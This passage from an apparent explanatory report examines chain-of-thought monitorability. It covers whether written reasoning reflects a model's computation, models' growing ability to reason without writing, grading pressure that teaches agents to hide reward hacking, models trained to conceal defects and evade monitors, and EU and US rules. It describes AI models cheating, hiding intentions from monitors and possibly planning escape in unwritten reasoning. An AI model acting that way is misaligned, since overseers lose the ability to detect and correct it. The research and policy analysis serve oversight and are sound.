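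Some of the writing did reflect real uncertainty. The researchers had the monitor mark each place where a model backtracked, reconsidered ("wait, let me check") or had a sudden realisation. These passages appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's confidence. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the passage and the shift occurred at the same step. An overseer who sees the database agent change its mind about a backup therefore has some reason to think it was really undecided, but shouldn't assume that the sentence before the change caused it.

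### Comparing the two step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine smaller open models on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and science. They divided each chain of thought into steps and checked at each step whether the model had settled on the right answer internally and whether the text had stated it yet.

The researchers used a logit lens to judge when the model had internally settled on the answer. The lens takes the activations at a middle layer and feeds them directly into the part of the network that chooses the next word, skipping the remaining layers. If the correct answer got a probability above 0.3, the researchers counted the model as having settled on it. In a ten-step chain where the model settles at step 3 and the text gives the answer at step 8, the lens and the text disagree at steps 3 to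 7 and agree at the other five, for a score of 50%.

The average score was 61.9%. In 58% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text continued as if the model were still deliberating. The researchers call these confabulated steps, but add that the term describes the timing and that the steps may do something the lens cannot detect.

Part of the evidence for this label is circular, because the researchers defined confabulated steps as ones where the internal signal hardly changes, then reported that the settled answer never changed during them. In a more convincing test, they replaced the text of such steps with other material, and the models' final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

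The lens also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses a model that has settled on a wrong one. The scores vary widely, too, and the variation is hard to explain. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% and Gemma 3 27B scored 13%, so an overseer could not apply the 61.9% average to some other model. On GPQA-Diamond, however, all nine models scored between 70% and 81%, so the timing of the text matched the model's fairly well on the questions where *Reasoning Theater* also found the least performative reasoning.

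Li and colleagues report that agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. This doesn't refute the necessity argument, because a chain can be necessary and still badly timed. If a model needs three steps of text to find the answer and then writes seven more, removing the whole chain would hurt its accuracy, but the timing score would still be poor. The finding is a problem for anyone who reads the later steps as a record of how the model decided.

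### What a perfect score leaves out

Developers need a quicker way than these experiments to tell whether their models' reasoning is getting worse, and the 0-to-4 scores for legibility and coverage are meant to provide one. A language model reads the question, the chain of thought and the answer, then scores them by following written instructions. For coverage, 0 means that the chain has none of the necessary steps, 2 that it is missing several important ones, and 4 that it contains everything, as a complete mathematical proof would. Wrong turns and long-windedness don't lower the coverage score as long as the necessary steps are there.

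Emmons and colleagues scored a model's reasoning only on hard problems it had solved. They reasoned that if a model solves a problem it could not do without writing, the necessary reasoning must have taken place, and the rater can check whether it is on the page. When the scores are converted to percentages, all five models they tested scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99% on both. The few failures included solutions from GPT-OSS 120B that its reasoning never mentioned or supported.

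The rater has no access to the model's internal computation and does not test whether changing the reasoning would change the answer. A complete proof that the model wrote after settling on its answer would score 4 for both legibility and coverage. GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage on a group of tests that included GPQA-Diamond, where *Reasoning Theater* found that the model had often settled on an answer before its written reasoning reached it. These results are compatible because a chain of thought can contain every step a reader needs even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

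Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a way to track how monitorable models are by default, and recommend separate tests for models that are trying to evade a monitor. They also tell developers to watch for models that hide bad reasoning by claiming to have guessed, since a chain of thought gets full marks for coverage if it states that the model guessed at random on a multiple-choice question.

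High scores are good evidence of faithfulness only if the model could not have solved the problems without writing out its reasoning. That was a reasonable assumption about GPQA-Diamond in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since answered 89% of the questions without any written reasoning.

### How much models can now do without writing

That figure comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which ran Astra on 37 benchmarks with written reasoning turned off. The researchers confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens on any of some 71,000 attempts. Astra matched or beat its predecessor GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, by very different margins:

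| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The lookups are the clearest test of the necessity argument because each one depends on the one before it, as with Anna's managers. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups.

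The UK's AI Security Institute measured the same ability with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best previously tested model. In the institute's own summary, Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

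The benchmark study gives a similar figure for mathematics. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. On 897 competition questions, Astra's time horizon was about 24 minutes, with a 95% interval from 17 to 41 minutes.

Its estimate across all subjects is much less certain. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, and the researchers had too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. Their usual method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no upper limit. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every problem. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, and their best guess is between 15 and 40 minutes. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on problems that take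 a few hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is above eight minutes.

Even eight minutes would be much faster progress than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, though with a very wide interval.

But the time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to what a model can hide. A student spends much of that time on reading, slow arithmetic and ideas that lead nowhere, and a model may recognise at once a method that the student has to discover. Astra's abilities are also uneven, and its horizon on KenKen, a number-grid puzzle, was about 15 seconds. Nobody has shown whether planning a sabotage is more like KenKen or more like competition mathematics, at which Astra is very good.

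### Recurrent depth and better prediction

Recurrent depth weakens the necessity argument because looping through some of the layers lets a model perform more dependent steps in one pass. The intermediate results go back to an earlier layer as lists of thousands of numbers, so they don't appear in the text a monitor reads.

The loops reuse the same weights, so a developer can add depth without making the model larger. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped research model that could run more loops on harder problems after training. Someone running such a model can change how much of its reasoning has to appear in writing by changing the number of loops.

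If Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the longest chain of steps a model can take without writing any down at most doubled between the two. That is hard to reconcile with an increase from 6 minutes to 40, unless each step now achieves much more.

OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, and also after some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship, calls the correlation strong, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. It is less clear why better prediction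 would have this effect. One plausible reason is that a model with more knowledge can recall a result that a weaker one would have to derive. If recalling a theorem replaces twenty steps of algebra, a problem that used to need several passes through the model may need only one, even if the architecture has no loops.

This is harder to deal with than a single risky design. Developers can decide not to build recurrent models, but better prediction is their main goal in training a base model.

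Astra also benefited from text that carried no information. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens don't add layers to the model, but they give it more positions at which to compute in parallel. So a model may benefit from writing at length even if the words hardly matter, and an overseer should not take a long chain of thought as proof that it contains the model's reasoning.

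### What still has to pass through the text

Commenters on the time-horizon post disagreed about how bad this is. One worry was that a few minutes of unwritten planning is enough for a model to consider whether it wants to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help it find out how. On a long job, it could do this repeatedly. A more hopeful view was that even an hour would not be enough to plan a long campaign or get past good monitors, as long as AI companies were competent.

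The architecture gives some reason to hope that written reasoning shows what produced the answer. To build an hour-long plan from ten six-minute plans, each starting from the conclusion of the last, a model must normally write those conclusions somewhere in its reasoning or actions, even if it can make each short plan without writing. For some time to come, a project that takes a person several days should therefore leave traces in the text, though the model might not make them easy to read. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that checked only their actions, so overseers cannot simply rely on the action log instead.

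When agents do write their reasoning, it remains very useful. In two of the 37 benchmarks, Astra monitored an agent for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases in the benchmark where it could read both the agent's reasoning and its actions, and 54% in the one where it could see only the actions.

The company with the database could test how much its agent depends on written reasoning, if the developer lets it turn the reasoning off. It could run the job on a disposable copy of the database 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without. If the agent looks for a backup about equally often in both, it does not need the text to make that choice, and a sentence about backups in its chain of thought is weak evidence of why it looked. If it looks far less often without reasoning, the sentence is probably part of what leads it to check.

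## Whether rewarding or watching a signal spoils it

If writing about backups leads an agent to check for one, a developer may be tempted to reward it for writing about them. The agent might then check more often, or it might only write about backups more often.

### Two ways to earn the same points

Goodhart's law describes this risk. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People now usually use the term more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

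Suppose a developer trains the database agent on simulated jobs. The agent earns 10 points for deleting the duplicates and 5 more if it writes in its reasoning that it checked the backup. It loses 1 point for the time it takes to check. In a fifth of the jobs the backup is too old, and an agent that has checked stops without deleting the duplicates, so it doesn't earn the 10 points. An honest agent averages 0.8 × (10 + 5 − 1) + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 12 points.

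| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Deletes without checking or mentioning the backup | 10 |
| Checks, and stops if the backup is too old | 12 |
| Writes that it has checked, and deletes without checking | 15 |

The reward encourages checking, which now scores higher than silence, but it encourages the false sentence even more. The training algorithm responds only to the score, so it will tend to favour the false sentence as long as the model sometimes writes it. If the model never writes it, the algorithm cannot reinforce it, which is one reason a little pressure may do no harm.

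The developer could change the result by comparing the reasoning with the log in a share *q* of the runs and deducting 20 points for a false claim. Lying would then average 15 − 20*q* points, so honest checking would earn more once *q* was above 15%. But this works only because the log records whether the agent checked, so it would not work for an intention to deceive someone, which no log records.

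### Penalising bad thoughts

In 2025, Baker and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem. They first found that a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading an agent's reasoning. They then reduced the agent's training reward when the monitor found an intention to cheat in that reasoning. A little of this training made the agent cheat less and become more capable, but with too much, it learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

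That order makes sense because, at first, the model announces its cheating in most of the runs where it cheats, so penalizing the announcement in effect penalizes the cheating. Runs with unannounced cheating are rare, but they escape the penalty, so training gradually makes them more common. A developer who relied on the monitor would see flagged cheating fall throughout, and could not tell from its reports when actual cheating had stopped falling. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the gains from training on the reasoning so that they can keep trusting it.

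The same thing can happen with monitors that read other parts of an agent's work. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, suggest an alternative to penalizing the model. When a monitor flags a run, their method confines what the model learns from that run to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. This prevented cheating in their experiments, including some that the monitors could not detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

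### Grading reasoning by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought, partly because of Baker and colleagues' result. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company broke this policy without noticing. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that it had shown the reasoning to graders in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

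OpenAI showed a draft to outside researchers, who published their own assessment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says the company's main arguments are that letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

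Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It was still concerned about things that a model writes very rarely. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalized only those runs. That would be 15 runs in a million (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and its monitorability score would not change because the rest of its reasoning would be the same. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the grading had suppressed evidence of this general kind.

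Whether so little pressure could have an effect depends on the size of the whole training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood guessed it might be ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, too rarely for OpenAI's tests to detect, the pressure would have applied to up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks even this fraction of the run could be more training than almost all published studies used to measure how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

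OpenAI had tried to answer this by deliberately grading reasoning in several experiments. All but one affected more samples than any of the accidents had. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but a model might stop making rare admissions faster than it changes its general tone.

The damage in Redwood's scenario would matter more to the developer than to a company using the model. An agent that had stopped mentioning a wish for power would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while taking it, so the company's monitor would work about as well as before. But the developer would lose an early warning that something was wrong with the model.

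Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

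A small training run at Google DeepMind shows that such exposure can do harm. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which analysed a run that was not part of any released model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Grading is therefore the likely cause, though one small run is a poor guide to how much grading a frontier model can tolerate.

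Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows two ways that rewarding only the output can make reasoning less revealing. First, a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the text before it, so reasoning that sounds safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces both. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did.

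Redwood suspects that this kind of spillover could matter more than the accidental grading, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing the grading. But training on results can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* links this improvement to models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer contexts sometimes reduced them.

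### More control over the reasoning

A model can tailor its reasoning to a reader only if it has some control over what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this control in 13 reasoning models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Individual models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

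Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both declines were reassuring, since developers were giving their models more time to reason and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI cautioned that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for what overseers fear, which is that a model with a bad aim will keep that aim out of its reasoning.

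That reassurance ended in September, when the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model succeeded on 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking on 1.7%. Because length affects control, comparing chains of similar length is fairer than comparing overall averages. The March tests also missed at least one model with far more control than those they covered. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models, and that nobody knew how much control it had when it came out because the benchmark did not exist.

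A model may be able to control its written reasoning without using that ability to mislead anyone. But experiments suggest that models can write differently when they know they are being monitored. Greater control could therefore make reasoning less reliable when it is observed, even if nobody grades it.

In November, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. Better prediction and some architectural changes let models do more without writing, as the previous section described. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

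The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, but the sharpest fall in the March results came from one small model that practised only mathematics. Frontier models practise many kinds of task. Some of these probably reward following detailed instructions, and that skill could carry over to the reasoning. If so, part of the increase in control is a side effect of making models do what users ask, and developers would be reluctant to reverse it.

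Training on model-generated data could also pass on the effects of past mistakes. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on earlier models' outputs, so a new model may inherit bad reasoning habits even if no grader sees its chain of thought. A developer could therefore obey a ban on grading chains of thought and still release models whose reasoning was less and less reliable.

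### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If leaving reasoning alone will not preserve it, developers could try to improve it, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Earlier attempts to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly brought only limited and inconsistent gains, and training against a monitor also gives the model something specific to evade. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, which requires no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour.

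It is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The training estimates it in three steps:

1. For a single prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output.
2. The researchers calculate how probable the model would find each output after its own chain of thought, and after each of the others.
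3. They divide the output's probability after its own chain by its average probability after all the chains, take the logarithm, and divide by the length of the output. The result is the reward.

Suppose the database agent attempts a job four times, and on one attempt it deletes the rows immediately. In its chain of thought for that attempt, it writes that the backup can wait. The output has a probability of 0.8 after this chain and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before the adjustment for length is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains contain only "I will follow company procedure", the output is equally probable after each, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

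Anwar and colleagues add two refinements. They cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of chains earn nothing extra for being more informative, which concentrates the training on the least informative ones. They also try to prevent private codes. The model's own probabilities determine the reward, so it could score well by writing "blue" before every deletion if it had learned to associate the word with deletion. The training therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to give "blue" a new meaning.

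The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to keep its reasoning short. On graduate-level science questions, this training had lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics. This is the least impressive of the three results, because rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the new method here.

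The other two models misbehaved. The researchers had trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to pass the visible tests on coding problems, whether or not its code worked, while evading a monitor. The third model was another version of GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-service agent. The researchers had used invented documents to teach it to conceal product defects, and then to tell it about a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down. Its reasoning became harder to read, even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning and nobody graded its chain of thought.

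In the table, the last column multiplies the rate of misbehaviour by the share that the monitor missed:

| Model | Misbehaved | Share caught by monitor | Misbehaved undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

The coding model also produced working code in 49% of cases instead of 11%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement in detection. When the researchers rewarded length alone until the reasoning was about equally long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

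Most of the fall in undetected cheating came from the coding model cheating less. The researchers showed that it had largely switched to chains of thought that already led it to write correct code. The training did not fully undo the damage to the customer-service model, which had denied defects less than 1% of the time before it saw the documents. A version without the penalty for new meanings stopped denying defects altogether. But on the coding problems, that version raised false alarms to 20% and produced working code only 21% of the time.

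The method also helped a model with undamaged reasoning. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the reasoning predicted with 75% balanced accuracy, up from 64%, whether the answer would be unsafe, even though the reasoning had become slightly shorter. The evidence is weaker that the training makes reasoning affect the answer more. On the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, which could easily be chance.

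### What informative reasoning can still omit

These results are good evidence that rewarding reasoning doesn't have to spoil it. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much of the gains would remain after further training, or if a model adapted to evade monitors. They found no meaningful increase in controllability on the science questions after controlling for length, but they cannot guarantee that their training never teaches a model to manipulate its reasoning. They have also not yet extended the method to agents that take many steps, where scoring alternative continuations takes a lot of compute.

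High mutual information is not enough to make reasoning monitorable, either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same approach, proves that a monitor needs some mutual information but may still fail to extract that information or may misinterpret it.

A further problem is that reasoning can predict an output perfectly without giving the reason for it, as "I will refuse this claim" predicts a refusal. If a benefits system would send an applicant the same refusal whatever it wrote beforehand, the refusal is equally probable after every chain of thought, so every chain gets a reward of zero. The training would not teach the system to mention the applicant's religion, even if that was the reason for the refusal. It is better suited to behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next, as an agent's cheating often does.

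### Which requirements create pressure

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to predict which rewards on reasoning are safer. If writing the text that scores well also leads the model to compute a good answer, the rewards for the text and the answer support each other, and the reasoning stays useful. For example, a model that has to track a series of coin flips benefits from recording each one correctly. The two rewards conflict if a model is rewarded for planting a backdoor in code and penalized for mentioning it. Experiments on both tasks, using different pairs of rewards, broadly supported the predictions.

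On this view, a developer can fairly safely train an agent to report the date of the last backup, because the developer can check the date and the agent has to look it up. Training it to give a written assurance is much riskier, because the agent can earn the reward by writing the assurance without looking anything up.

Blocking an agent is harder to classify. If the company's monitor stops any deletion when the reasoning looks wrong, that alone doesn't change the model. But if the developer later trains the model on records of which jobs succeeded, the blocked jobs will count as failures, and the monitor's verdicts will become part of the reward. Leaving the blocked jobs out of the data would weaken the pressure to satisfy the monitor but not remove it, because the developer would still be reinforcing only runs that the monitor had passed.

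A requirement to publish monitorability scores puts pressure on the developer first, and how much of that pressure reaches the model depends on what the score measures. If it rates legibility and coverage, a developer could raise it by teaching the model to write complete arguments after it has settled on an answer. A test that compares a monitor's verdicts with known facts, such as whether a coding agent cheated, would be harder to inflate this way, though a developer could still do so by training on the test cases.

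Even if the department left the chain of thought ungraded and trained the system only to write good separate explanations for benefit applicants, the system might start writing its chain of thought for applicants too. Using a different model to write the explanations would avoid this, but they would be less likely to reflect how the first model decided.

A ban on grading reasoning puts no pressure on the reasoning, but a ban worded to cover every reward that depends on the chain of thought would also forbid the training that Anwar and colleagues propose. Someone would also have to detect breaches, and OpenAI discovered its own only after releasing the models.

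## What a rule could require and what rules require now

The EU's AI Act has no rule on whether developers may grade a model's reasoning. Its main rules on visible evidence concern the staff who oversee an AI system and the people its decisions affect, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). A system that decides benefit claims would be high-risk, but an agent that removes duplicate customer records probably would not, even though it can delete a company's whole database.

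### Faithful or only understandable?

Four articles of the Act bear on attention signals, as does one article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

| Provision | What it requires | Must the signal be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | Logs must record events, but need not give reasons |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Operation transparent enough for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | Not expressly |
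| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations for people who suffer from a decision | Not expressly |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Largely, since a 2025 court ruling |

Articles 12 to 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and credit, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

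It is less clear whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, applies yet. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and Article 113 does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right seems to apply already. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. A department could argue that, until December 2027, it has no high-risk system to explain.

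Article 14, which goes into the most detail about overseers, says they must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, and must remain aware that they may rely on it too much. To interpret the output, they can use "the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap appears to be such a tool, but the article doesn't require anyone to show that the heatmap marks what the model used. A court might read that requirement into the word "correctly", since a misleading heatmap can lead to a wrong interpretation. But a radiologist can correctly interpret a score of 10 as a high risk of cancer without knowing what produced it.

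Under Article 86, the benefit applicant could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A false answer about the system's role would presumably break the law. It is less clear whether a list of plausible reasons that the department put together after the refusal would also break it, because the article doesn't specify how closely those reasons must match the system's computation.

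### The procedure actually applied

The ruling on the GDPR, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, comes closer to requiring faithfulness. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula would not be enough. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

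An explanation that reads well but describes a procedure other than the one used would fail this test. The court also suggested that a company might satisfy it by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. An authority can check such a statement by changing the data and running the assessment again, much as an altered-document test checks whether an agent used a policy page.

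This works well for a credit score with a few dozen inputs. If a language model reads a benefit applicant's whole file, even its developer may not be able to say what procedure the model applied. The department could still rerun the claim with one detail changed. The ruling also concerns automated decisions, so it may not help the applicant if an official genuinely decides each claim and treats the model's output as one piece of evidence among several.

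### What the EU code covers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions chains of thought in the part available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This chapter is meant for developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They call the code "a voluntary tool" and the chapter "a way of complying" with some of the AI Act's obligations.

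Those obligations are binding even on a developer that rejects the code. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that helped to shape the chapter, explains in its commentary *GPAI Code of Practice* that such a developer would need other evidence, such as independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and could expect more scrutiny. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta declined.

The code mentions chains of thought in several roles:

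- **Mitigation.** Its examples of safety measures include filtering out training data that might lead to unfaithful chains of thought. They also include "emerging" techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning".
- **Reporting.** Before releasing a model, developers send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, a report that covers any material changes in risk. One example of what to include is whether the model's chain of thought has become "less legible by humans".
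- **Access.** Developers give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chains of thought where these are available.
- **Testing.** One way to show that an evaluation is sound is to use reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings".

Only the commitment on access is worded as something developers "will" do with chains of thought specifically, and it has exceptions, such as for models no riskier than one already assessed. The rest are examples, so a developer could comply without using them. The last is the only one under which reasoning should be both legible and faithful.

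Constantin is right that these reports go to the AI Office, but the code does not require a monitorability score. The code's example is about legibility, and a chain of thought can stay legible while revealing less about misbehaviour. A developer would probably still have to report such a change, since the same passage covers any information relevant to whether the developer's safety measures work. The public may never see the details, because developers need only publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

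Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). She objects that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and she wants a public classification that would make them disclose those choices. For chains of thought, such disclosure could reveal that a developer had called its model monitorable after testing it only on easy tasks.

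American state laws require less on this point. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, mentions chains of thought or readable reasoning. SB 53 comes closest by making developers report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, which a developer might discover by reading the model's reasoning. In December 2026, Congress was still considering bills on frontier AI, and no federal statute required readable reasoning.

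### Five rules compared

If lawmakers wanted to go further, they could choose from at least five kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it measures | Who checks | Cost to developers | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish monitorability scores | How well monitors can use the reasoning | Developers, or outsiders with access | Low | Choose flattering tests |
| Reach a minimum score | The same, against a threshold | A regulator or auditor | Possibly high | Train for the test |
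| Limit designs that hide reasoning | How much reasoning a design allows between written tokens | A trusted third party | Possibly high | Hide more reasoning within the limit |
| Give auditors the raw reasoning | Whatever the auditor investigates | The auditor | Moderate, mainly for security | Allow too little time or too few transcripts |
| Show reasoning to users | Whether some reasoning appears | Any user | Low to build, but competitors may copy it | Show a polished summary |

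Delaney and colleagues argue that developers may need help to coordinate, because each could lose business by keeping its models readable while competitors do not. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. The right choice depends on the "monitorability tax", by which they mean everything given up to keep a model monitorable, and on how that tax compares with the benefit to society. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish evaluations, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that researchers look for ways to monitor new designs in case efforts to preserve current designs fail.

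### Scores and thresholds

Davies and Bearman (2026) make the most developed proposal for disclosure in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They start from 21 candidate measures and recommend five disclosures: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, how legible the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much monitoring improves when the monitor can read the reasoning.

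They want several tests for faithfulness, because no single test catches every failure. For example, a developer can reword a chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops. A drop suggests the exact wording carried information a reader would miss. The developer can also plant hints, or alter the reasoning and see whether the model still succeeds.

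Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much the reasoning helps monitors, but only partly reported each of the other four items. The developers used different definitions and tests, so their figures are hard to compare.

The proposal would not entirely solve that problem, because it deliberately lets developers choose the test. This makes it harder to train a model for one known benchmark and lets developers adopt better tests as they appear. It also lets each developer choose the test on which its model looks best. A regulator could limit such selection by requiring one common test alongside the developer's own and replacing the common test regularly.

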